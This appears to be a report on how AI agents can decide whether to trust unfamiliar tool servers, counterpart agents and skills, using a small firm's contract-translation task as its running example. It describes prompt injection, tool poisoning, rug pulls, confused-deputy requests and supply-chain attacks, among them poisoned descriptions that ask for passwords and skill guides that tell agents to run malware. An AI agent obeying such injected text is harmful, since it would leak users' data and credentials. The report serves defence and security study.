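# How AI agents can decide whether to trust services they have never used

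## What an agent risks when it connects to an unknown service

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task for a user by calling tools and other services. In most current agents, a large language model plans a step, calls a tool or service, reads the result and plans again. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and bears the loss if the agent trusts the wrong party. Developers used to choose an agent's tools in advance, but agents now increasingly find services themselves during a task. Some of those services belong to operators (the parties that run them) that neither the agent nor the user has dealt with before.

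The idea of programs that find one another and do business is about thirty years old. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle was the individual agents' lack of the general reasoning needed to use the network, not the network itself. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, so the old question of whom such a program should trust is now a practical one.

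*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats the search for new services as one more action in the agent's loop. When the agent judges its tools insufficient, it queries a source such as a directory and adds the results to its available tools. The risk depends on who controls the directory. In a company network, an administrator controls it, and in a consortium, the members have agreed on terms beforehand. In what the draft calls free-form search, anyone on the internet may offer a service, and no contract exists. These services can also point the agent to others, so the number of unknown services may grow as the task proceeds.

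### The protocols and the directories

Two protocols carry much of this traffic. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way for agents to discover and call functions. A program that offers such functions is called a tool server, and it may run on the user's machine or on the operator's. It supplies a list of its tools with descriptions, which the model reads to choose among them. In July 2026, the software kits for building with MCP passed 400 million downloads a month, four times the level at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Repeat downloads inflate that number, but the protocol is in wide use.

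Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for handing a whole task from one agent to another. The receiving agent, run by another party, is called a counterpart agent. It is described in an agent card, a file at a fixed address on the operator's domain. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the card lists the agent's identity, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. An agent card is one kind of manifest, a machine-readable statement of what a service is, offers and asks for. Under the A2A documentation, client agents read the card to determine whether a counterpart agent suits the task, so their first judgement rests on text the other party wrote.

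Services often publish no agent card. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, probed the hosts in a large catalogue of companies that offer APIs. In all, 20,185 hosts answered, but only 65 providers served a card. MCP's equivalent, the server card, arrived only in October 2026, and Lumar's *MCP server card* describes its adoption as being at the early pilot stage.

A registry is a public directory that lists packages, tool servers or agents by name. The official MCP registry holds no code. Each entry gives a server's name, its location (a package in another registry or a web address) and instructions for launching it, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The registry checks that the publisher controls the domain or GitHub account in the server's name, but leaves code scanning to the package registries and the marketplaces that copy its entries.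 A listing is therefore good evidence of who controls a name but weak evidence of anything else. Community members can report malicious entries, which the maintainers then remove, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) launch announcement.

Finding unfamiliar services is likely to get easier for agents sooner than judging whether to trust them. API Evangelist, a site that follows interface standards, describes a May 2026 draft by people at Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face that sets out a way to search across published tool servers and agents but leaves authentication to the underlying protocols.

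### A contract to translate

Suppose a small firm uses an AI purchasing agent to deal with its suppliers. A supplier abroad has sent a renewal contract in Polish, which nobody at the firm can read. The agent can open the firm's email and past contracts and spend small sums. It has no translation tool, so it looks for one.

The agent finds two services that could translate the contract. The first is a translation tool server that isn't listed in any registry. The agent found it through a link in another tool's documentation. Its operator offers it both as a package to run on the firm's computer and as a remote service. The second is another agent that sells translation, and its agent card advertises legal translation and a price per page. The contract contains the supplier's prices, bank details and a confidentiality clause.

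### Three exposures

If the agent installs the package, a stranger's code runs on the firm's machine. The Model Context Protocol specification states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". Unless the firm confines the program, it runs with the permissions of the account that launched it, so it can read files unrelated to the contract and send them elsewhere without the agent passing them on.

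The second risk is the text the service sends. Its tool descriptions enter the context, which is the text the model works from, before the agent calls any tool, and the results of each call enter it afterwards. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from other text phrased as instructions, and exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. The MCP specification advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That advice is hard to apply to an unknown service, because the agent reads the descriptions partly to decide whether to trust the server.

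The agent also sends out data, credentials or money. A translator has to see the text, so the firm can reduce this exposure, for example by removing the bank details, but cannot eliminate it. MCP's rules require the user's explicit consent before data leaves, but the protocol cannot enforce them. Model Context Protocol's *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (2026) describes a draft extension for file transfers that has the user approve each file before it is sent. When no user is present, as with a purchasing agent that works overnight, only the agent's policy controls what is sent.

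| | Code on the user's machine | Text in the model's context | Data, credentials or money out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tool server | Yes, with the launching account's permissions unless confined | Descriptions and results | Anything the program can read and transmit, with or without the agent's help |
| Remote tool server | Not directly | Descriptions and results | What the agent sends, including any access tokens |
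| Counterpart agent | Not directly | Card, messages and finished work, often over several exchanges | What the agent sends or pays, and what the counterpart passes on to others |

Where the table has "Not directly", text from a remote service can still lead to the other two exposures through tools the agent already has. If the purchasing agent can run commands or send email, an injected instruction could make it do either. The remote version of the translation server keeps the operator's code off the firm's computer, but it isn't safer in every respect, because the firm can no longer examine that code and the operator can replace it at any moment without anything changing on the firm's side.

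A2A treats a counterpart agent as opaque, so the purchasing agent sees its card and the progress of the task, but not its model, memory, tools or plan. Ghumare notes that such an agent will typically call tool servers of its own to get the work done, so it may pass the contract to parties the firm never hears of. The counterpart also pursues its operator's interests. The operator of a tool server has interests too, but a simple translation function takes a text and returns one, while a counterpart agent can bargain, ask for more documents and adjust its offer to what the purchasing agent accidentally reveals.

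The counterpart may also be working for someone else without its operator's knowledge. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that an agent with a good reputation can still be manipulated while it is running, through injected instructions or through the tendency of language models to go along with whoever is talking to them. For instance, an earlier customer's document could have planted an instruction that remains in the counterpart's memory. The counterpart could then leak the firm's contract even though its operator is honest and its record is clean.

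Agents already deal with one another in large numbers. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, cites one marketplace where 69,000 bots had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million, with no shared way to establish trust. The figures are second-hand, and Kroehl's company sells a way to establish that trust. The average transaction was about 30 cents, which suggests that most have so far put little at risk.

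### Tool poisoning, rug pulls and confused deputies

Three kinds of attack are common enough to have names. One is tool poisoning, which hides instructions to the model in a tool's description or output. For example, a translation server's description might end with a line telling a firm's agent to include the firm's saved passwords in every request "for verification".

A rug pull is a change that makes a service malicious after the user or agent has approved it. A translation server might translate contracts accurately for two months and then, after an update, start sending copies of them all to a competitor.

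The confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else, is an older problem in computer security. Suppose the counterpart agent, which has no access to the firm's archive, asks for last year's contract "to keep the terminology consistent". The purchasing agent does have access, and it sends the file. The Model Context Protocol security guide describes a more technical version, in which a malicious client exploits a tool server that relays requests to a third party's service. The client obtains an authorisation code without the user's proper consent.

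A check that works against one of these risks can be useless against another. Reading the description carefully might expose a poisoned tool, but a service that will later carry out a rug pull looks exactly like an honest one when it is approved. A scanner would find nothing in the archive example because none of the code is malicious.

### What it means to trust a service

The word "trust" can cover several different questions. Authentication establishes who the other party is. Reputation is what others report about its past conduct. Competence is whether it can do the job, and honesty is whether it will act as agreed. Trust itself is the user's willingness to accept the risk of using the service for a particular task.

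Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a blockchain-based trust system for agents called ERC-8004, observes that decentralised identifiers establish identity and web certificates authenticate domains, but neither is evidence of how a service behaves. The ERC-8004 proposal, published by Ethereum, acknowledges the same limit. The system can show that a registration file belongs to a given agent, but it cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or that they are not malicious. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note that a suitably secured computer can likewise prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. They add that a source's standing is often a strong proxy for the quality of its data, which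 is why people rely on it and why attackers benefit from impersonating trusted sources.

A service can also be competent but dishonest, or honest but incompetent. A skilled, dishonest translator could return a flawless English contract and sell the supplier's prices, while an honest but poor one might translate an obligation as an option. The firm can't read Polish, so it would probably notice neither problem.

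Hu and Rong define trust as the expectation that another party is both competent and willing to do a task, held by someone who stands to lose if the expectation is wrong. Trust is also specific to the task, so one may trust an agent for one job and not for another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes trust from reputation. Reputation is a public history, the same for everyone who looks it up, while trust is a private threshold that each delegator sets for the context. A service's record may be good enough for translating a lunch menu but fall well short of what a contract requires, even if the service has done nothing wrong.

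### Six bases for trust between agents

Hu and Rong sort the reasons one agent might rely on another into six kinds. Some of their labels are unusual, especially "brief," which means a credential.

| Basis | What the relying party goes on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party, such as a certificate or an audit | The issuer may be careless, and the credential can outlast the good conduct |
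| Claim | The service's own description, such as an agent card | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what ran or what happened | It is costly, and a harmful program can run exactly as specified |
| Stake | A deposit that the operator loses for misconduct | Someone has to establish the misconduct, usually after the harm |
| Reputation | Ratings and history from earlier dealings | It builds slowly, and false identities and collusion can distort it |
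| Constraint | Technical limits on what the service can do | The limits may fail, or may block useful work |

Unlike the other approaches, constraint reduces the need for trust rather than providing a reason for it, so it works equally well with unknown and familiar services. A2A by itself supplies mainly claims, along with some constraint and ordinary web credentials, and leaves the rest to whoever deploys it.

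Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They recommend proof and stake for the actions that can do the most damage, and would use reputation to help rank candidates but never to replace the other checks. They analyzed designs without running experiments, and their advice may be hard to follow in the contract example. Proof requires a task that someone can specify and check, and evidence that a certain program ran does not establish that "shall" was the right word. A deposit deters misconduct only if somebody can show that the translation was bad or that the leak came from the translator. The firm would need a second translator to show that the translation was bad, and it might never find out that there had been a leak.

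## How attackers have exploited package registries and agent tool markets

Programmers have long installed code written by strangers. A typical web application relies on hundreds of reusable pieces of software called packages. A program called a package manager downloads them from a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Most packages are installed only because another package needs them, so the programmer never chose them. A programmer can readily see a package's name, history and publisher, which is about what an agent can see of an unknown tool server. Attackers have exploited all three, and the record of their attacks shows how long others took to notice.

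### Familiar and invented names

Typosquatting means registering a name that people will mistake for a well-known one. In July 2017 an attacker published an npm package called crossenv, which was the name of the popular cross-env without the hyphen. It worked like the original, but it also sent the attacker the user's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords. A user reported it thirteen days later. Victims could have caught this by comparing the name with the one in the original project's documentation.

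Language models have made a variant of this attack possible because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers the invented name, the next person or agent to install it gets the attacker's code instead of an error message. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent packages by having 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checking every package they named against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that didn't exist. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

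An attacker can only exploit an invented package name if models produce it repeatedly. To test this, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name never came back for 39% of the prompts, but it came back every time for 43%, so many of these names are predictable. Lanyado (2024), a security researcher, registered an empty package under one such name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. That package was harmless, so its three months online are weak evidence of how fast a registry would catch a hostile one.

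The models in the 2025 study are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer package names. More recently, Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install tool servers they remember from training data, even though the maintainers have since abandoned them and serious flaws remain unfixed. In either case, finding a name in a registry gives an agent very little reason to trust it. The agent would also need to check when the package first appeared, who publishes it and whether anyone still maintains it.

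### A long good record

event-stream was a small npm package with roughly two million downloads a week. Its author no longer used it, and in 2018 he handed the publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a new dependency (another package that event-stream would bring in), and on 5 October a version of that dependency arrived with hidden code for stealing from users of one Bitcoin wallet. The code did nothing visible anywhere else, which helps explain why it lasted 46 days. A programmer eventually found it while chasing an odd warning message. The published package contained code that was missing from its public source, so a comparison of the two would have exposed it. A more cautious user might also have wondered why a stable package had a new maintainer and a new dependency within days of each other.

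The attack on xz, a compression tool present on most Linux systems, took more patience. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 the project released a version with a backdoor that could let the attacker control some machines through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it 34 days later after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Here too the released archive differed from the public source, although much of the malicious code was also in the public source, disguised as test files.

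In both cases the good history was real. But the people who controlled the package at the time made that history, and a package keeps its name when control passes to someone else. In the xz case, the attacker even earned part of the good history.

### A real maintainer's account

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can publish malicious updates under a package's existing name and history. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud automated the theft. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found one that allowed publishing to npm, it released infected versions of that programmer's own packages, which then infected others. It reached more than 500 packages, and researchers raised the alarm about a day after the first infected release. Comparing the updates with the previous versions would have revealed a large new file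 and a script that ran during installation.

A descendant of that worm, ChainDrop, struck on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) traces it to the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 150 million downloads a week. The attacker used the account to change the source code, then let the project's own release process publish the result. The first eleven infected packages therefore carried valid build provenance, a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a piece of software. Packages in the May 2026 attack on TanStack had also carried valid provenance. ChainDrop then spread by itself, reaching 444 packages in under four hours. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) names Deliveroo, Picsart and Qlik among the companies whose packages it hit.

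Detection was fast. The infected keyv release appeared at 09:35 UTC, the first public alarm came at 10:17, and npm replaced the release with a safe one at about 11:15. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed four minutes later. According to Datadog's *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026), a comment from the maintainer's account had warned at 09:08, 27 minutes before the infected release, against publishing anything until somebody had investigated the repository.

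A user who checked only the provenance would have accepted the infected keyv. Comparing it with the previous release would have worked better, since the only differences Likhith found were two new files and an altered settings file that ran one of them during installation. The library's own code was identical. Another clue, according to Microsoft, is that many new versions of the packages the worm infected later had no corresponding change in the public source.

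### The defences that followed

A lockfile records the exact version and hash (a digital fingerprint) of every package in a project, so each later installation fetches the same files. It would have kept ChainDrop out of any project that locked its packages before 4 August and did not update that day. It does not protect the first installation or later updates.

Package managers have also stopped automatically running install scripts, which let a package execute commands during installation, before anyone uses it. pnpm, an alternative to npm, turned them off by default in January 2025, according to Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code*. GitHub (2026), which runs npm, announced the same change for npm 12, where users must approve each package whose scripts may run. ChainDrop still relied on install scripts when it appeared four weeks after npm 12's release on 8 July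 2026. Its reach suggests that many users were running older versions or had approved scripts from too many packages.

Blocking these scripts prevents only one kind of attack. On 14 July, six days after npm 12 appeared, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on the AsyncAPI packages in which the hostile code ran when a program loaded the package, not when someone installed it. ChainDrop also planted settings files in source repositories that would start it when a programmer opened the folder in a popular editor or began a session there with the coding agent Claude Code.

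Registries can also strengthen publisher login. npm supports two-factor login, but some publishing tokens (stored passwords for automated use) bypass it. Datadog found that ChainDrop looked for these tokens when it used stolen npm credentials to spread. npm 12 begins to phase them out, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. That should slow the next worm, but it would not have prevented the first eleven releases, for which the attacker needed only the maintainer's GitHub account, not an npm token.

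Quarantine shortens the time a bad package stays available. PyPI's administrators can block installation of a suspicious project before they are certain it is bad, because quarantine doesn't delete the project and they can restore it if the report turns out to be wrong.

### What a waiting period stops

With a waiting period, the package manager ignores any version published too recently, for example within the last three days. pnpm has applied a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. Robert notes that npm has offered one since February but leaves it off by default. After ChainDrop, Elastic's *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) and Microsoft both recommended waiting before adopting new releases. How much a wait would have helped can be judged from how quickly the malicious versions were detected.

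| Attack | What the attacker exploited | Time from hostile release to discovery | Would a three-day wait have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossenv (2017) | A familiar name | 13 days | No |
| event-stream (2018) | A long good record | 46 days | No |
| xz (2024) | A long good record | 34 days | No |
| Shai-Hulud (2025) | Real maintainers' accounts | About a day | Yes |
| ChainDrop (2026) | A real maintainer's account | 43 minutes | Yes |

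These are famous cases, not a representative sample, but the split makes sense. A worm that publishes hundreds of packages in an afternoon is hard to miss, while an attack that stays quiet on most machines can go unnoticed for weeks. Extending the wait from three days to a week would not change any row, and two weeks would avoid only one more attack, crossenv. Waiting also slows worms, because they spread through people who install the newest version within hours. If most users had waited a day, ChainDrop would have had few machines to steal new credentials from.

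xz is a partial exception. The major Linux distributions hold new software in test versions for months before it reaches their stable releases, and the backdoored xz was still mostly in those test versions when Freund found it. A wait of months did stop that attack for most users, although few companies would accept such a delay for all their software.

A waiting period also delays security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting the hole that a new version closes, a three-day wait leaves users exposed for those three days. npm's release notes list a warning for cases where the waiting period blocks a security fix, and a setting that exempts chosen packages. Exemptions help, but someone has to judge whether an urgent fix is genuine, because an attacker can label a hostile release as a security fix.

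Waiting three days before installing a new release would still mostly work against worms if everyone did it, because security companies scan new packages automatically as they appear, whether or not anyone installs them. Likhith's company flagged the ChainDrop releases within minutes of publication. Universal waiting would work much less well against attacks like event-stream and xz, which people discovered by using the software and noticing something odd. If all users had waited, they would have made those discoveries later. Some malware also goes unnoticed for far longer than three days. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that came to light in October 2026 after publishing eight malicious packages since August 2023.

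An agent in the middle of a task usually can't wait three days for a translation, but it can still apply the rule by choosing the newest version that is old enough, or by skipping a service that appeared yesterday.

### The same attacks on agent tools

The first known malicious tool server in real use followed the pattern closely. In September 2025, someone copied the genuine tool server of Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, and published the copy on npm as postmark-mcp. It worked as expected for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. The agent would have noticed nothing, because each email went out and the tool reported success.

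All fifteen clean versions of Postmark-MCP were released within about two days, since ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September. An agent would have needed to check the release dates, not just count the versions, to see how short this record was. Koi, the security company that discovered the malicious change, nevertheless presents it as the betrayal of a tool that users had come to trust over time. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day is also doubtful, because it assumes that about 300 organisations were using the tool, whereas Paubox's *Malicious MCP server found in fake 'Postmark-MCP' package* puts total downloads at 1,643.

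The public malware database listed postmark-mcp on 26 September, nine days after the hostile version was released, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Waiting ten days before installing a new release would therefore have avoided the attack, but waiting three days would not. A simpler check, available from the start, was to look at Postmark's documentation, which lists its official tools. Postmark had never published its server on npm. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this did not protect users who had already installed it.

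Attackers then moved to skills, written instructions that teach an agent to do a particular job. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name. The copies appeared on the skills marketplace skills.sh by 5 July 2026 and were harmless at first. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The skills stayed up for about three more weeks, until Zenity reported them at the start of August. By then the marketplace showed 1.7 million installs of the copied skills, but that figure counts repeat installs, and the number of victims is unknown.

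During the same weeks, this attacker also published two packages containing similar malware on PyPI. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The attacker and the aim were the same, so the difference in detection probably comes from the markets. Several companies watch PyPI continuously, and evidently nobody was watching the skills marketplace as closely. A waiting period relies on other people finding the malware before it ends, so it offers far less protection in a market where few people look.

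In February 2026, researchers at Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for one popular agent, and found 341 malicious ones (Tech Newsday, *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace*, 2026). All but six of these seemed to belong to a single campaign. OX Security submitted a malicious tool server to eleven marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. Island, another security company, counted more than 800 fake skills and tool servers on GitHub, which appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues.

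OX also studied the servers already on offer. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), by the leader of OX's security research team, covers 15,465 entries in five registries, with 5,095 distinct hosts among them. About 2.3% of the host names no longer led anywhere. Six of these belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the buyer would inherit the server's identity and receive requests from any agent still set up to use it. Another 0.45%, or about 23 hosts, ran through services that people typically use to share something from a home computer. OX also lists the 15.6% of hosts outside the United States as a risk, but location matters mainly to firms with rules about where their data may go. These figures don't count malicious servers, but they show how little anyone checks a server before listing it. OX sells products that do such checking.

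In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported tool servers on GitHub that were advertised as helping traders on two cryptocurrency exchanges. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the servers ran malware on Windows computers as soon as the agent started them, before it called any tools. Many agents ask the user to approve each tool call, but that would have been too late to stop the malware from running. The malware replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own, and those addresses had received about $49,900.

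The servers also looked popular. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the attackers' projects, and 1,222 of them appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. A bot had written nearly all the updates that made the projects seem active. One of these projects came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. In those searches, an agent that picks the top result with plenty of stars and recent activity would have chosen the attackers' project.

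### Where agent tools differ from packages

Much of the experience with packages also applies to agent tools. Attackers copy trusted names, or build up a harmless record and then change the product. The same checks can expose them, such as comparing the name with the vendor's own documentation, looking at dates instead of counts, and examining what changed since the last version. For software that runs on the user's machine, lockfiles and waiting periods work much as they do for any other package, but only if the software comes from a registry. The fake exchange servers came straight from GitHub, which package scanners don't cover.

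Remote services are harder to check because the operator can change the code without the user seeing it. The user therefore can't use pinning, which means recording the exact version or hash they approved and refusing anything else. They can't use a waiting period either, because there is no release date to count from. Reading the published code isn't enough, since OX points out that a remote server can run code quite different from the code in its public repository.

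Plain text can also be an attack. The instructions in the Paperclip copies contained no malicious program, but a setup guide told the agent to fetch one. The main files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful step was in a second document that the agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip. The text also described this as the only supported installation method and warned against the genuine package. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, notes that such skills don't need a conventional software flaw because they use the access the agent already has. Blocking install scripts doesn't help when the agent reads the instruction and runs the command itself.

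Finally, agents may install and use tools without a person checking them. A programmer who adds a package at least sees its name and may hesitate over a strange one. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware*, reports a case from October in which a fake project led coding agents to install software that gave attackers remote access to developers' computers. Island believes that some attackers now plant fake tools specifically for agents looking for a new capability. A manager at ReversingLabs, commenting on postmark-mcp, noted that one malicious line of code in a tool server can run hundreds of times a day without anybody reviewing it.

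Automation could also help the defender. Most of the checks in this history are simple, but people skip them because they are tedious. An agent could run them before every installation. Many of the checks, however, need something genuine to compare against, such as Postmark's documentation or the previous version of keyv. The translation server that the purchasing agent found does not imitate a well-known service, and the firm has never used an earlier version of it, so the agent could not determine from such comparisons whether its operator is honest.

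## Signed manifests, publisher identity and changes after approval

The purchasing agent has no genuine original to compare the translation server with, but it can still try to establish who publishes the server and whether the version it uses next month will be the one it approves today. Both checks rely on hashes and digital signatures.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An agent that stores the hash of a manifest can therefore detect any later change to it.

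A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered message.

Most manifests use JSON, a text format in which the same content can appear with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. Such differences would change the hash, so signer and verifier first convert the manifest to one standard form, a step called canonicalisation. *Cartograph* (2026), a proposed system for finding tool servers, computes the signature σ on a manifest C with the signer's private key sk as follows:

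σ = Sign(sk, canon(C without σ))

Here canon sorts the fields alphabetically and removes unnecessary spacing. The calculation must leave out the signature field because the signature doesn't exist yet. Checking a signature takes less than a millisecond, so an agent can do it every time.

### Verification, step by step

Suppose the agent that sells translation has a signed agent card, and its operator uses the domain translator.example. The purchasing agent would check the card in five steps.

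1. It obtains the card, either from the fixed address on translator.example or from a directory that holds a copy. To substitute a different card, an attacker must control the domain, the web server or the directory. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address to which clients send their work.

2. It finds the publisher's public key. An A2A signature comes with a key identifier and sometimes a web address for the key. An agent that accepts a key from any address in the card has checked nothing, because a forger can sign a false card with a new key and link to that key. The agent needs a key it already trusts, or one from a place that only the named publisher controls. An attacker then has to take over that place.

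3. It checks the signature. To pass, an attacker must steal the private key or get the publisher's own systems to sign a hostile card, much as ChainDrop's attacker got keyv's release process to issue valid build provenance. Removing the signature may be easier. A2A makes signatures optional and recommends that clients verify them when present, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A client that did only this would accept an altered card with no signature at all. It could close the gap by refusing unsigned cards from any publisher that has signed before.

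4. It checks that the key belongs to the claimed name. An attacker must take over whatever links the two, such as the domain or the publisher's account. Alternatively, the attacker can register a similar name, such as trans1ator.example, and pass the check as its rightful owner.

5. It compares the card's hash with the one the user approved. An attacker must make the change somewhere the hash doesn't cover, or persuade the user to approve the new version. At a first meeting there is no approved hash, so this step helps only later.

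The security of these checks also depends on how the developer configures them. In the agent framework AG2, the developer supplies a list of acceptable signature algorithms and a function that chooses the key. AG2's *Card signing* advises keeping the list short, because an attacker may otherwise trick the verifier into checking the signature with the wrong algorithm.

An encrypted web connection already provides part of this protection by showing that the agent has reached whoever controls the domain, but only while the connection lasts. The agent can also check a copy of a signed card that it got from a directory, because the signature stays with the card.

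### Tying a key to a name

The fourth step is the hardest to do well. Anyone can make a key, so something else has to connect the key to a name the user recognizes.

The simplest way to link a public key to an operator is through control of a domain. An operator who can edit the domain's records in DNS, the internet's directory of names, publishes the key there or on the domain's website. In Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, a version for agents, the DNS record holds the service's address and public key, and the service proves that it has the matching private key. The proof does not cover what the service can do. Rodriguez's *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) proposes that each domain publish its keys with start and end dates, so that an operator can replace a key without interrupting the service.

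Domains are cheap and change owners. OX Security found expired domains behind listed tool servers, and anyone who bought one could publish a new key for it. An agent that had recorded the old key would notice the change, but one that had recorded only the domain name would not.

The official MCP registry ties server names to GitHub accounts and domains. According to the Model Context Protocol publishing guide, a server name beginning with io.github.alice requires a login to Alice's GitHub account, and one beginning with com.example requires control of example.com. To prove control of a domain, the publisher places a public key in its DNS records or at a fixed web address, then signs a timestamp with the private key. The registry tries every valid key that the domain lists, so a stolen old key should keep working until someone deletes its record. For names that belong to a GitHub organisation,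 the registry now lets only the organisation's owners publish. Previously, any member could overwrite the organisation's servers.

The registry also checks that publishers control the packages their entries point to, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules. An agent that reads an entry relies on the registry having done these checks properly. An attacker with the maintainer's GitHub account, as in the ChainDrop case, could pass the GitHub check.

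MCP's authentication rules govern how a client gets permission to call a server, but they do not verify the server's publisher. They also stop a malicious server from obtaining access tokens meant for another service. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the rules from the protocol's launch, when there were none, to the July 2026 revision.

A2A cards have had a signature field since version 0.3, and version 1.0 specified the signing procedure. Ghumare notes that the Python and JavaScript software kits already include functions for signing cards and checking signatures. A valid signature shows that the card hasn't been altered, but the client still has to decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. If the key comes from the operator's website, a signed card is still vulnerable if the domain is compromised.

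Signed cards must also be rare, because few domains publish agent cards at all. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid agent cards, so an agent would seldom have a signature to check even if every card were signed.

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that does not depend on a domain or platform. It leads to a document listing the keys that control it. By itself, a DID is no more informative than a key, and an operator can create as many as they like. Verifiable credentials supply information about a DID's holder in statements signed by another party, the issuer. For example, a translators' association could issue a credential stating that the holder of a certain DID is a member. The purchasing agent would check the association's signature, then ask the translation service to prove that it holds the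 key for that DID. The firm would still have to know the association's key and trust its admission standards.

Credentials can also limit what a service reveals about itself. Ordinary agent cards expose every capability to anyone who looks, so *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes cards that let an agent show only selected parts. The draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026.

| Link between key and name | What an attacker must take over | Status |
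|---|---|---|
| Domain control | The domain, its DNS account or its web server | In wide use for websites; the agent version by Rodriguez is a proposal |
| MCP registry namespace | The publisher's GitHub account or domain, or the registry | In use, though the registry is officially a preview |
| Signed A2A agent card | The publisher's private key, or the place where clients look up the public key | Available in the software kits, but optional |
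| DID with verifiable credentials | The holder's or issuer's private key, or the issuer's judgement | The credential format is a web standard; its use in agent manifests is mostly proposed |

### InterSAGE's tool manifest

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how credentials could work in a manifest. Under its design, an agent that claims access to an outside tool must present a credential from that tool's operator. Suppose the translation agent advertises that it consults another company's specialist glossary of Polish contract law. Its manifest for the glossary might look like this.

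| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The glossary company's DID |
| Subject | The translation agent's DID |
| Permissions required | Network access |
| Capabilities provided | Looking up Polish and English legal terms |
| Endpoint | The glossary's web address |
| Interface hash | A hash of the description of the glossary's inputs and outputs |
| Proof | The glossary company's signature |
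| Endorsement (optional) | A signature from the Global Agent Registry |

The whole design relies on the registry in the last row as its authority. The registry issues and signs an identity card for each agent, containing the agent's DID, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever use. The card also ties the agent to a developer, a code package, an operator and a place of deployment. Someone who stole only the operator's credentials could not pass off different code as the original developer's.

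When the purchasing agent finds the translation agent, it checks four things about the glossary manifest. The issuer's signature must be valid. The subject must match the translation agent's own DID, so that a rival can't use a copy of the manifest. The permissions required must fall within the maximum on the translation agent's identity card. If the card allowed only network access, for example, a manifest that also asked to read files would fail. The manifest must also not have expired or been revoked.

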